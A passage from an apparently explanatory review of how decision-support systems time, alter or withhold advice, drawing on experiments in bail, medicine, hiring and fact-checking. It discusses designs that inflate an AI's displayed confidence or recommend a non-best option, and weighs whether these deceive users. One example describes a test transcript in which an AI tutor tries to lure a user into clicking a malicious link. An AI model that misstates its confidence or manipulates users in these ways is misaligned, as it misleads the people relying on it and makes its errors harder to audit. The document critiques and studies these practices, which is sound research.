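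The effect depended on how participants rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 of 455 who rated themselves highest, withholding some of the advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The two effects roughly cancel out across the whole sample, so the rarity of advice alone seems unlikely to explain the large difference in Noti and Chen's experiment. However, their random arm withheld advice on three-quarters of predictions, while this system withheld it on only two of eight decisions.

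Gaps in the advice mainly kept the self-rated experts from growing tired of it. When their first choice was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while the rate in the group with gaps rose from 61% to 67%. The group with gaps also reported less mental effort. Actual accuracy did not predict who would benefit, so the benefit depended on feeling like an expert.

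Two features of the design complicate this result. The instructions told the group with gaps in its advice that the AI gives advice when it judges its input to be beneficial, although the timing was random. The experiment therefore tested less frequent advice together with a promise that it was selective, as a real system would probably offer. The group that always received advice also got two recommendations to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that annoyance at these recommendations explained the result, but with so few self-rated experts they could have missed such an effect.

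If frequent advice makes people less engaged, a system should save it for the cases where it matters most. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a policy that gives no advice in familiar situations to keep people engaged for difficult ones. The simulated people were right 91% of the time under this policy, compared with 85% when they always received advice and 77% when they never did. But the simulation assumes that unnecessary advice reduces engagement, and the finance experiment supports this only for people who consider themselves experts.

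### Fewer false alarms and more missed violations

The learned policy scored higher, but it also changed the kind of error people made. Compared with constant advice, it cut the false-positive rate from 38.0% to 22.9% but raised the false-negative rate from 41.8% to 51.4%. Participants therefore rated as low-risk more than half of the defendants who later violated the terms. The training labels would produce this pattern, because they favour advice that lowers estimates.

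To see whether the exchange is worthwhile, consider 1,000 defendants, of whom 298 would violate the terms if released:

| | Constant advice | Learned policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among the 702 who would behave | 267 | 161 | −106 |
| False negatives among the 298 who would not | 125 | 153 | +28 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 392 | 314 | −78 |
| Total cost if a false negative costs 4 | 766 | 773 | +7 |

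The policy avoids about 3.7 false alarms for each additional missed violation, so it is worse than constant advice if a missed violation is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The court in the running case treats a missed violation as 4 times as bad, so it would do slightly better with constant advice.

This calculation assumes that the court detains everyone with an estimate above 30% and releases everyone else, no matter how much worse it considers one error than the other. But a court that considers a missed violation four times as bad as a false alarm should use a threshold of 20%, which would produce different error rates. A threshold between 30% and 40% suits a court that considers a missed violation about twice as bad as a false alarm. The learned policy would lower that court's weighted total of errors by about 10%.

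The break-even ratio also depends on how many defendants violate the terms. Noti and Chen give a second violation rate of 32.6% for their dataset, which lowers the ratio to about 3.3. Both rates describe defendants whom judges had chosen to release. If detained defendants are riskier, the ratio would be lower still for a court that used the system for everyone. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, so 3.7 is a rough guide.

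A designer could avoid the problem by making the training labels reflect how serious each type of error is. With a threshold of 20%, only examples where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 20% would matter, and defendants who violated the terms would count four times as much as those who complied. The policy would then advise people to raise an estimate across the threshold whenever the risk was above 20%, instead of above 42%. The experiment did not include such a policy.

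### Predicting whether the person will listen

Noti and Chen's policy estimates whether the advice is better than the person's first answer, but not whether the person will accept it. TeamRules, a method from *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022), also estimates the chance that the person will accept advice on a new case. It does this with a model trained on a record of the person's past decisions, how confident they were in each, and whether they accepted advice that contradicted them.

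TeamRules then searches for a set of if–then rules that would reduce errors in the cases where this person tends to accept advice. A rule might recommend a diagnosis of heart disease for any patient with a certain combination of symptoms. The search also penalizes each recommendation that contradicts the person, because an expert has to spend time reconciling the two opinions. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a wrong decision, ten contradictions are worthwhile only if they prevent at least one mistake. The original system gives advice when a rule covers the case and the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 50%.

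That cut-off can suppress valuable advice. In a later version, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, replaced it with a comparison of expected costs. The system contradicts the first answer if:

chance of acceptance × (expected cost of first answer − expected cost of advice) > cost of reconciling them

Suppose a doctor decides not to treat a patient who has a 40% chance of disease. A missed disease counts as a loss of 4 and needless treatment as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 without treatment and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 with it, so accepting advice to treat would reduce the expected loss by 1.0. If the doctor accepts such advice only 30% of the time, giving it still reduces the expected loss by 0.3. Under the new rule, the algorithm therefore advises treatment if reconciling the two opinions adds a loss of less than 0.3, whereas the 50% cut-off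 would suppress the advice.

The comparison estimates the chance of disease from the patient's recorded features alone, although a doctor's decision not to treat may itself be evidence that the patient is healthy. It also assumes that the doctor is equally likely to accept the advice whether the first answer was right or wrong. If people accept advice more often when they would otherwise have made a mistake, as the evidence in the previous section suggests, the rule undervalues it.

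The developers tested both versions only on simulated people. In one test of the 2022 version, on loan decisions, reconciling opinions carried no penalty and the simulated people accepted advice only where they were weak. Their error rate was 22.9% alone, 11.1% with TeamRules and 10.0% with a system that always advised. Withholding advice has little benefit when people already know which advice to ignore. But when the simulated people accepted advice only where they were already strong, constant advice raised their error rate from 22.0% to 41.2%, while TeamRules learned to give them no advice.

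In a test of the 2024 version, the simulated doctor often failed to diagnose heart disease in younger patients, and a missed case counted three times as much as a false diagnosis. TeamRules prevented 70% of the doctor's missed cases, compared with 26% for a conventional system that always advised. TeamRules also led to many more false diagnoses, so the total number of errors rose by 18%, but the weighted total fell. With the conventional system, errors rose by 41% and the weighted total hardly changed.

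### Forcing a first answer or waiting for a request

Simpler designs need no model of the person. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they follow advice. Participants were asked to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed it only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

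When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time with the three slower designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people without AI on the same pictures. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the slower designs. These figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so the slower designs seem to have made people reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

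The 199 participants were too few to reveal any difference between the three slower designs. They rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice, and tended to rate the designs that best reduced overreliance worst. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort.

When advice is given only on request, people ask for it when they feel unsure, so someone who is confident and wrong will not ask. A system that has seen their answer can contradict it. Feeling unsure is also a poor guide to whether advice will help, as Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) found in *Should I stay or should I show?*, using data on people who sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent ones. Participants were right 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. A policy of showing advice on the emails that were hardest for a model to classify never did better than showing none.

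Giacchetta and colleagues trained a different policy, which does not use the person's first answer, on the decisions of two groups of people, one with advice and one without. For each case, the policy estimates how often people would err with and without advice, and it shows advice where the estimated reduction in errors is largest. The researchers then ran two studies with 545 new participants, who each classified 20 emails or 20 distorted photographs. Some participants could request advice on up to 6 or 14 items. For the others, the policy chose which items came with advice, within the same limits.

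On the photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the policy chose when to show advice and 77% when they chose for themselves, a statistically significant difference. On the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, with no detectable difference. The policy may have helped less on emails because participants were less willing to follow advice they had not requested. On the emails that the policy selected, they followed requested advice 96% of the time and unrequested advice 85% of the time. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value information more when they have chosen to see it. But people who request advice are probably less sure of their own answer, so they would be more likely to follow it anyway.

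### Extra time and attachment to the first answer

Requiring the person to answer first takes time, and how much this matters depends on why the organisation introduced the machine. If it wanted to save labour, this requirement removes most of the saving, because the person has to examine every case before seeing any advice. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model, for instance, could no longer accept a reliable AI's answer without reading the application.

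When people must answer first, withholding advice can save some time. Sessions in Noti and Chen's experiment lasted an average of 19.9 minutes with the learned policy, 23.3 minutes with constant advice and 20.1 minutes with none. The learned policy took about four seconds less per defendant than constant advice. But sessions with perfect timing lasted 23.2 minutes, even though participants received about as much advice as with the learned policy, so the amount of advice cannot fully explain the difference. Participants in all five arms had to give a first estimate, so the experiment does not show how much time that step adds.

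People may also become attached to an answer once they have recorded it. This could explain why the clinicians in the first section rejected so much correct advice, and why Noti and Chen's participants adopted so little of the constant advice. But everyone in those studies had to answer first, so the results don't prove that recording an answer was the cause. People can also anchor on advice they see before answering. Noti and Chen report that the most accurate predictions in Green and Chen's experiment came from the design that required people to make their own estimate first.

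Having the person answer first helps most when the machine makes errors that the person can catch. In the experiment with meals, the slower designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when it was right. If those effects stayed the same, the designs would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79% of the time. They could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if its mistakes were unusually harmful, such as recommending the release of dangerous defendants.

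## Changing what the recommendation says

A designer can also show advice on every case but change its content, as in the bail example, which used a higher cut-off for recommending detention. The system might recommend something other than the best action, display a confidence level above or below the model's actual estimate, offer several answers instead of one, or present evidence without an answer. People may take any of these at face value, so altering advice raises questions of honesty that withholding it mostly avoids.

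### Advice for people who follow only some of it

In one field experiment, merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite this result and ask what a system should recommend if people are likely to override it. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done before the system existed.

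Their main example has two steps, described here in medical terms and with the values multiplied by 100. A doctor first chooses between the usual drug, worth 50 to the patient, and a new one, which brings an early benefit of 5. With the new drug, the patient gains another 50 if the doctor changes the dose a month later and loses 50 if not. By habit, the doctor prescribes the usual drug and would not change the dose of the new one.

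The best plan is to prescribe the new drug and change the dose. The table shows what happens if the system recommends that plan.

| What the doctor does | Value | Chance if θ = 1 | Chance if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual drug | 50 | 0 | 1/2 |
| New drug, dose changed | 55 | 1 | 1/4 |
| New drug, dose not changed | −45 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average value | | 55 | 27.5 |

Patients get 50 when their doctor has no system, and much less when their doctor follows half of the recommendations. The best advice for the doctor who follows half is to stay with the usual drug, because the new drug is worth 5 + 50θ − 50(1 − θ), which reaches 50 only when θ is 0.95.

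Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ignoring adherence, or how often people follow the advice, can make results arbitrarily worse than existing practice. Advice designed for the right adherence level never does worse than existing practice, and its results never worsen as adherence rises. Once adherence is high enough, the best advice is the plan that would be best if people always followed it.

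The harm in the example comes from the second step. If the doctor always changed the dose when advised to, recommending the new drug would help no matter how rarely the doctor prescribed it. A hard-to-miss reminder might therefore be better than recommending the inferior drug.

When decisions do not affect each other, partial adherence reduces the benefit of advice but does not change which advice is best. A judge who ignores half of all recommendations at random will decide those cases the same way whatever the system recommends. Low adherence alone is therefore no reason to alter bail recommendations. Altering the advice helped in the hiring experiment because participants' overrides depended on what they knew about the applicant, a dependence this model leaves out.

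The loss from ignoring adherence also depends on people's existing habits. In a simulation of machine maintenance, the loss was up to 13% of the achievable return when operators' habit was never to repair anything. When they already repaired broken machines, it was at most about 0.5% if they followed at least 35% of the advice, and up to 4% if they followed less.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested their method only in simulations, but they describe a simpler version used in Alibaba's warehouses. Researchers there changed the recommended box size for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

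### Showing more confidence than the model has

Many systems display the model's confidence next to its answer. Designers usually want this number to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. But Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people can do better when the number is too high.

They first collected about 7,900 answers from 246 people in the United States on four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising sarcasm. Participants gave an answer and their confidence on a slider, saw the advice, and could then move the slider. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time. It raised accuracy from 64–73%, depending on the task, to 74–77%, but participants would have done better by copying it.

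The researchers then trained two small neural networks on these answers. One predicted whether a person would move the slider, which happened about half the time, and the other predicted how far. Using the networks in place of real people, the researchers searched for the display rule that led to the best final answers:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β))

Here L is the log-odds of the original confidence. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged, a larger α moves it further from 50%, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and the displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The rule cannot change which answer the system recommends. The version that fitted the data best made the advice look considerably more certain.

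In a test with 50 new US participants per task, the exaggerated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In another test, with UK participants and two tasks, it raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall (8.5 on paintings and 1.7 on photographs of cities).

Exaggeration helped because participants gave too little weight to advice that was better than their own judgment. But exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so it helps less when the advice is less accurate. In the researchers' simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

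Exaggerating a weaker AI's confidence can do harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was 70% accurate. People were right about 65% of the time on their own. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the AI's average displayed confidence was also 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it was 80% and 6.5 points when it was 60%.

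Applying one display rule to everyone also misleads people who interpret the numbers correctly. Suppose one judge in the running case, where the threshold is 20%, treats every probability as less extreme than it is, halving its log-odds. To compensate, the designer doubles each probability's log-odds before displaying it. The table shows the results for two defendants with risks of 15% and 30%.

| Judge | Honest display (15% and 30%) | Exaggerated display (3% and 16%) |
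|---|---|---|
| Halves the log-odds | detains both | releases the first, detains the second |
| Takes numbers at face value | releases the first, detains the second | releases both |

The exaggeration corrects the first judge's mistake but makes the second judge release a defendant who should be detained.

Later research looked for numbers that are more useful but still true. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that confidence should also be aligned with the user's own judgment. Suppose a machine gives a group of defendants a risk of 20%, and 20% of them would offend or abscond. The rate is 15% among those who worry the judge and 25% among the others. With a threshold of 20%, the judge should release the defendants who seem worrying and detain the others, which no judge who responds sensibly to both signals would do.

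The solution is to adjust the number to fit the judge's first impression, showing 15% for the worrying defendants and 25% for the others, each accurate for its group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 participants. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess.

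For some players, the researchers chose the visible cards so that the players' confidence would conflict with the AI's. Adjusting the AI's numbers to these players' stated confidence increased the share of best possible guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the player's first guess was already the best one and weak when it was not. The adjustment removed less than half of the largest misalignment, so a more precise adjustment might produce a larger gain. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also make learning the best decision policy more efficient.

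### Offering a shortlist

A system can also offer a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies systems that require the person to choose from the shortlist, so the person does not have to judge when to trust the machine.

A method called conformal prediction builds the shortlist:

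1. A classifier gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. For a batch of calibration cases with known answers, the designer records how far the right answer's score falls short of 1.
3. The designer picks a miss rate, such as 10%, and finds a cut-off that about 90% of these shortfalls do not exceed. With m calibration cases, the cut-off is the shortfall ranked (m + 1) × (1 − miss rate) from the bottom, rounded up.
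4. For a new case, the shortlist contains every answer whose shortfall is within the cut-off.

With 120 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 109th smallest shortfall. If that is 0.8, the shortlist includes every answer that scores at least 0.2. A blurred photograph that scores 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for bear gets a shortlist of cat and dog, while a clear one that scores 0.97 for cat gets cat alone. About 90% of shortlists will contain the right answer, provided new cases resemble the calibration cases. This is an average, so the rate may be lower for difficult photographs.

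A person who must choose from a shortlist will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. Lowering the miss rate, the share of shortlists with this omission, makes the shortlists longer and less helpful. For example, someone who is right 76% of the time alone and gets shortlists with a 5% miss rate must choose correctly from 80% of the shortlists that contain the right answer to be as accurate as they were alone.

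Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested such shortlists on 2,751 people, who made about 194,000 choices among 16 image categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. Participants who had to choose from the shortlist were consistently more accurate than those who could select "Other" and give a different answer, across the range of miss rates that worked well. This is probably because most shortlists contained the right answer, so answering outside the shortlist was usually a mistake.

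The best miss rate depends on how people choose, so the designer has to find it by experiment. The 120 calibration images in this study allowed 120 settings. To avoid testing each one separately, the researchers assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. They could then infer from each response what would have happened under many other settings. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, but on average participants did better with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

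*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that in many situations conformal prediction cannot produce the best shortlist, whatever miss rate is chosen. The method above adds answers in order of the classifier's scores, but the best shortlist also depends on which answers the person confuses. If people often mistake cats for dogs but never for trucks, the best shortlist may leave out "dog" and keep "truck", even when "dog" has the higher score. In simulations, a method that builds each shortlist step by step to suit the person found near-optimal shortlists and beat conformal prediction.

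Requiring people to choose from a shortlist can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, which Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. If 5% of shortlists omit the right answer and people would have got 60% of those cases right alone, the system causes this harm in 3% of cases. The paper shows how to keep the rate below a chosen limit using only records of unaided decisions, but a stricter limit can reduce accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also aims to avoid such harm by having the person and the AI build the shortlist together.

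Shortlists are most useful when there are many possible answers. A bail judge has only two options, so a shortlist contains either both, which gives the judge no guidance, or one, which leaves the judge no choice.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Instead of recommending detention, a system could tell the judge that the defendant missed two court dates last year. The judge would then have no recommendation to overrule, and could see whether that evidence was already in the file and avoid counting it twice. Experiments have tested similar designs, but most still displayed some form of answer.

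*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two alternatives to showing people a single answer, using 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions covered factual research, long texts, expert knowledge, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the model split each question into subtasks, participants helped with those where its confidence was below 80%, and the model then produced the final answer.

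| | No help | Top two answers | Delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. Overall, participants did about as well as the AI alone, which was right 37.7% of the time.

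Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as overreliance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to choose the first of the two answers, even when the second was correct, so showing two answers worked much like an ordinary recommendation. However, the margins of error for the two gains overlap, so the experiment does not show that people benefited more when the AI was right.

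Delegating subtasks had no significant effect on either group of questions. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on 20 questions that required finding and combining several facts, but the final answer was wrong on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model misunderstood the decision and divided the case into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the evidence it selected was of little use.

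This was also a poor test of showing people evidence without a recommendation, because the AI made the final decision. The paper is inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's own answers to the subtasks.

Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation can make people use their own knowledge less. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to screen job applicants. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both knew each applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also knew how well each applicant's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI did not know this. Participants always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, which came with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning.

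| AI's reasoning | Accuracy gain from private information | Agreement with the AI in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 77.3% |
| Brief | 16.2% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 15.0% | 81.7% |

Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more, even though they knew it lacked an important fact. The smaller gains somewhat overstate the harm, because reasoning also made participants slightly more accurate in the early rounds, which left them less room to improve. All three groups saw a recommendation, so the experiment measured the effect of adding reasoning to it and did not test reasoning alone.

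Research on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI systems, also suggests that the form of help matters. Xu and colleagues describe *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, a 2025 study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in which people and an AI checked factual claims. People were right 80.6% of the time and the AI 87.7%. Using the AI's judgment in some cases and people's in others gave 89.3%. Just showing people the AI's output was often ineffective, so they needed help designed for the task.

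Xu and colleagues tried similar combinations on a wider range of questions. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference far too small for their study to detect.

### Is altered advice dishonest?

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it is not ready for practical use. The objection to altering advice has four premises:

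1. People will take the displayed advice as a claim about the case.
2. The designer has knowingly made that claim false.
3. The benefit would disappear if the designer disclosed the change.
4. The designer could have used true information instead.

If all four hold, the designer is deceiving people unnecessarily. But the premises do not apply equally to every kind of altered advice.

A confidence of 80% has a definite meaning that anyone can check against the results, so an exaggerated number is false. A shortlist with a stated miss rate is true if the rate is correct. Requiring people to choose from it limits their freedom but doesn't make it false. Recommendations are harder to classify as true or false. "Prescribe the usual drug" is sound advice for a doctor who will probably forget to change the dose of the new one, but it is misleading if the doctor takes it to mean that the usual drug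 is the better treatment, as most doctors probably would.

Vodrahalli and colleagues defend exaggerated confidence as a possible nudge, since people who underestimate what 70% means might form more accurate beliefs if they see a higher number. This defence fails for anyone who already reads the numbers correctly, like the second judge above. Exaggeration also makes the system harder to check, because a hospital that finds too many errors among the "90%" answers cannot tell whether the model is faulty or its confidence was deliberately inflated.

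Li and colleagues are also concerned that the same technique could steer people towards choices that harm them, especially when someone has a financial interest in the outcome. They ask whether displayed confidence must always match accuracy or whether well-intentioned adjustments should be allowed, and they call for an industry standard.

Disclosure should remove the benefit of exaggeration for anyone who can reverse the display rule. A user who knows that 94% always stands for 80% will read it as 80%. Real users may not correct the figure this well. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with 126 new people, telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. The share who recognised an overconfident AI rose from 26% to 74%. But they also lost trust in its answers, instead of discounting its confidence by the right amount. Adoption of its advice fell from 70%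 to 46%, compared with 59% among people who knew that their AI was calibrated.

Accuracy with the overconfident AI improved by 8.0 points after disclosure, which was not significantly different from the 7.2-point improvement before disclosure. With the calibrated AI, accuracy improved by 12.5 points. Participants who received the disclosure also got feedback on practice tasks, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. Because exaggeration was already harmful in this task, the result also does not show whether disclosure would remove the gain that Vodrahalli and colleagues found.

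When altered advice works by giving people useful information, disclosing the alteration can increase the benefit. In the hiring experiment, the altered recommendations helped most when participants understood them. In the drug example, a system could explain that it recommends the usual drug because doctors often fail to adjust the dose of the new one. A doctor who will always adjust the dose could then choose the new drug and raise the patient's benefit from 50 to 55. But a doctor who wrongly expects to remember the adjustment, and does so only half the time, would reduce the benefit to 5.

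Designers can use truthful alternatives to exaggeration, though these may help less. Adjusting confidence to the user's first answer keeps the number accurate, but it raised performance by only about 2 points in the card game. The designer could also replace exact numbers with broad categories, which loses information. If "moderate risk" covers equal numbers of defendants with risks of 10% and 30%, a judge who knows that the average is 20% is right about the group but cannot tell the lower-risk defendants from the higher-risk ones. Categories can also mislead, for example if the designer labels every risk above 5% as "elevated" to alarm the judge. Stating how often defendants in each category offend or abscond would limit that effect.

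Another alternative is to give people accurate information about themselves. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and Wang, 2024) found that helping people match their confidence to their actual accuracy improved the performance of human–AI teams and made some aspects of people's reliance on the AI more rational. If doctors give too little weight to an algorithm's good advice, their hospital could show them how often they were wrong when they overruled it. This would encourage them to follow the advice more, as exaggerating the algorithm's confidence does, but without showing them a false number.

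## Automating some cases and leaving others to people

If people give too little weight to an AI's confident predictions, the organisation can let the AI decide those cases and give people only the rest, instead of exaggerating the predictions. This approach, selective automation, is the strongest alternative to withholding advice because it prevents people from ignoring or misreading the AI's recommendations in the automated cases.

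A designer who is free to automate must choose which cases to leave to people and what to show them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to make both choices from a single curve. The figures below come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

### A curve that summarises the person

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a statement is true. The AI estimates the probability x that the statement is true, and its estimates are calibrated. V(x) is the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides by itself, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The better of the two options has accuracy:

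W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

The designer doesn't need to know why V has the values it does. A person may have private information, distrust the AI or stop paying attention, and V reflects the combined effect. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic. The designer can estimate V from past decisions in which people always saw the AI's probability, if the right answers later became known.

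Predicting the effect of hiding some scores requires the further assumption that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Suppose scores of 30% and 70% are equally common, and the system hides them and instead tells the person that half of these statements are true. Accuracy should then be V(0.5), as if the AI had rated each of them at 50%.

Someone who combined the AI's estimate perfectly with their own knowledge would always do at least as well as the AI, so automating their decisions could save time but not improve accuracy. Automation improves accuracy only where people would have done better by copying the AI.

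### When to show, hide or automate

Suppose an AI rates 100 statements, 20 at each of five probabilities. An overconfident checker examines every statement but trusts their own opinion too much. A hurried checker accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least 70%, and investigates the rest well. The table shows how often each checker would be right.

| AI's probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
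|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Overconfident checker | 84% | 72% | 62% | 72% | 84% |
| Hurried checker | 90% | 70% | 75% | 70% | 90% |

The overconfident checker's curve is convex, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Hiding the scores of 30% and 70% would move those 40 statements to the middle of the curve and lower accuracy on them from 72% to 62%. Hiding any other mixture of scores wouldn't help either, so this checker should see the score for every statement they receive. But the AI alone does better on statements scored 10% or 90%, so it should decide those itself.

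The hurried checker's curve has a bump in the middle. If the system hides the scores of 30% and 70%, the checker starts to investigate those statements, and accuracy on them rises from 70% to 75%. Automating those statements would leave accuracy at 70%.

| Policy | Overconfident checker: right out of 100 | Hurried checker: right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides all, sees no scores | 62.0 | 75.0 |
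| Person decides all, sees every score | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Person decides all, sees only scores of 10% and 90% | 70.8 | 81.0 |
| AI decides all | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| AI decides at 10% and 90%, person sees the other scores | 77.2 | 79.0 |
| AI decides at 10% and 90%, person sees no scores | 73.2 | 81.0 |

A designer should sometimes blur extreme scores. Suppose people distrust certainty, and are right 80% of the time when the AI's score is 80%, 84% when it is 90%, and 80% when it is 100%. Showing a score of 90% for an equal mixture of the 80% and 100% cases would raise people's accuracy on those cases from 80% to 84%. But the AI alone would be right on 90% of them, so this only makes sense if a person has to decide.

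The same method works with average loss instead of accuracy. In the court example, the AI alone does worst at the 20% risk threshold, where release and detention both have an average loss of 0.8. At a risk of 50%, detention has an average loss of only 0.5. A court would therefore have most to gain from a judge's opinion on defendants whose risk is near 20% rather than 50%. It would also need to know the average loss from judges' decisions at each risk score, which is hard to measure because of the selective labels problem.

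### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 41,969 statements from Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and someone following its calibrated estimates would have classified 73.3% of the statements correctly. Participants saw a statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search, and entered their own estimate. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

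In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI, but not always on the same statements. When the AI gave 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by copying it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave 50%. This loss of effort was too small to put a bump in the curve of people's accuracy plotted against the AI's probability, and the curve was nearly convex.

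The researchers used this curve to predict how five policies would perform. In September 2024 they tested all five on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under every policy. When participants saw no individual scores, the system showed them the percentage of true statements among those they might receive. The "stoplight" policy sorted scores into low, middle and high groups and showed the average for the statement's group, which was 24%, 57% or 81%.

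| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide all, no scores | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide all, every score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide all, stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides below 39% and above 68%, no scores on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%, scores on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |

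The last policy was the best according to the curve, and it beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. But showing people the scores on the statements they received added only 0.2 points over selective automation without scores, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). It also took more of their time, partly because it gave them more statements. Advice helped much more when people had to decide every statement. Showing every score then raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and the stoplight did just as well.

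Asking people for their own estimates and combining them with the AI's would have added little. A statistical model that used both was right 75.3% of the time, barely more than selective automation.

The participants' main problem was overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had given their own evidence the right weight, but by only 0.1 points if they had given the AI's evidence the right weight. The radiologists in the earlier experiment had the opposite problem. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate their abilities and are more open to advice.

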